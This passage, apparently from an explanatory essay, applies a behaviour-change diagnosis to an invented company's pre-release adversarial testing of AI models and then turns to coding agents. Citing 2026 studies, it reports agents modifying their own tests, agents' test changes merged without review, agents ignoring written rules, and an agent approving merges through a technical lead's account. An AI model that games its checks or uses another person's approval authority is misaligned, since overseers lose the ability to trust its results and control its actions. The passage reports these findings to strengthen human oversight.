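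Reserving a day in 50 more releases would take 50 working days over six months, or about 3% of the engineers' time. The company chooses this option and plans to make the test result a condition of release later on. If it introduced both together, nobody could tell which had worked, and requiring the result without reserving time for the test would encourage engineers to submit meaningless results.

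### A trial that could prove the diagnosis wrong

A random draw assigns 50 of the next 100 releases to a plan that includes the reserved day and the other 50 to a plan without it. The same engineers and leads handle both groups, so differences between teams should not distort the comparison much. If news of an accident elsewhere makes everyone more careful, it will affect both groups.

The measure is the share of releases with a complete test in the log, run on the exact version the customer received and dated before the release. The company expects about 8 of 50 releases to have such a test without a reserved day, and about 22 with one, assuming the day stays free in 40 of the 50.

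The head of engineering writes down in advance that 14 or fewer tests in the group with a reserved day would count against the diagnosis, provided calendars show that the day stayed free. If the true rate were 43%, a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time. In that case, the engineers would most likely have overstated their willingness, and the next step would be to re-examine their belief that the test finds nothing.

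If the leads filled the reserved days with other work, a low number would instead mean that the engineers still lacked time, and the leads' barriers would need another look.

The comparison may understate the benefit, because an engineer who gets used to running the test may start doing so without a reserved day. If the company thinks an untested model could do serious harm, it should leave that model out of the trial and immediately reserve time for the test and require the result.

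### Tests run to tick a box

Once release requires a logged result, an engineer in a hurry can meet the requirement by reusing ten old attacks or testing an earlier version of the model. She can also run the test properly and ignore the answers. The number of logged tests would rise in all these cases.

The company can make this harder by recording the model version and the worst answers in the log. An engineer from another team could repeat one test in ten, chosen at random. The company could also count how many models it changed or held back because of a result.

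A fall in the share of tests that find a problem would be ambiguous. If 4 of the original 16 tests found a problem but only 4 of the next 80 do, the engineers may have become careless, or they may previously have tested only the models that worried them. The repeated tests would help show which explanation is right. The company should also count emergency exemptions, since a lead under pressure may come to treat every release as an emergency.

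### When a coding agent runs the test

Engineers increasingly delegate work to coding agents, AI systems that can plan a task, run commands and change files with little supervision. Suppose the engineers in the invented company have an agent run the adversarial test. The formal definition of behaviour behind COM-B requires muscles and a brain, so what the agent does is not behaviour. The diagnosis then covers only the behaviour of the people who instruct the agent and review its work.

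Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects. They divided the developers' supervision into seven stages, including planning, waiting, reviewing and updating the files that guide the agent in later tasks. One person can write an instruction in such a file once for all 12 engineers, whereas a test has to be run before every release. Writing the instruction therefore depends less on having time and more on knowing which instructions agents follow.

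The person who writes the instruction may not belong to the team. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer said that another team had set up the agent, and a second developer had kept the default settings. If the engineers in the invented case were in that position, interviewing them about their barriers would miss the person who could make the test a routine step.

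Written instructions do not guarantee that the test happens. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that just under half of repositories had a rule about checking work before declaring it done. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared agents' instruction files with 6,541 changes the agents had made in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

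Checks outside the model appear to help. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an evaluation in which agents complied with 88.3% of rules when software turned the rules into external checks, and 67.0% when the rules appeared only in the prompt. In one of the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, a developer wrote that written guidance could be "quietly deprioritised", but that a hook, a piece of code that runs automatically at a set point, "fires every time". For the invented company, a hook that starts the test after the last training run would be safer than a sentence asking the agent to remember it.

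Somebody still has to judge the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched agents at work and often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, so habits may have changed since. Also, 12 of the developers worked at one company, and most delegated fairly small tasks.

Relying on passing tests is risky because coding agents may modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out. Changes to tests may also get less scrutiny than other changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some changes without review accepted 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human developers, the figure was between 8% and 14% whatever the type of change.

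Even a recorded review may not involve a person. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents alone reviewed 58% of the agent-written changes that had a recorded review, and humans alone reviewed 8%. Some people may have read the changes without leaving a comment. The agent-only share was almost as high for changes written by humans, at 53%.

In the invented company, agents could make the original measure useless. Suppose an agent completes the test in 95% of releases, but engineers have time to read the answers properly in only 30%. If these are independent, a person makes an informed decision in about 29% of releases, while the log shows 95% as tested. Time is still the bottleneck, but engineers now need it to read the answers. The engineer's target behaviour would become "reads the worst answers in the agent's test log before the release and records whether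 the model should go out", and the lead would need to reserve time for that.

*What Should I Do?* (2026) suggests writing such rules as "skills", instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. One skill could require a person to approve every change to a live system, and another could have a different model review an agent's work. These are proposals, and agents might ignore the skills as they ignore other instructions.

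A sign-off also has to come from the person it names. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined 263 merges at a financial technology startup, all of which met the rule that someone other than the author must approve. In 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. The lead had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but no record showed which. The leads in the invented company could meet the release condition the same way, without anyone reading a result, so they should approve releases from an account that no agent can use.
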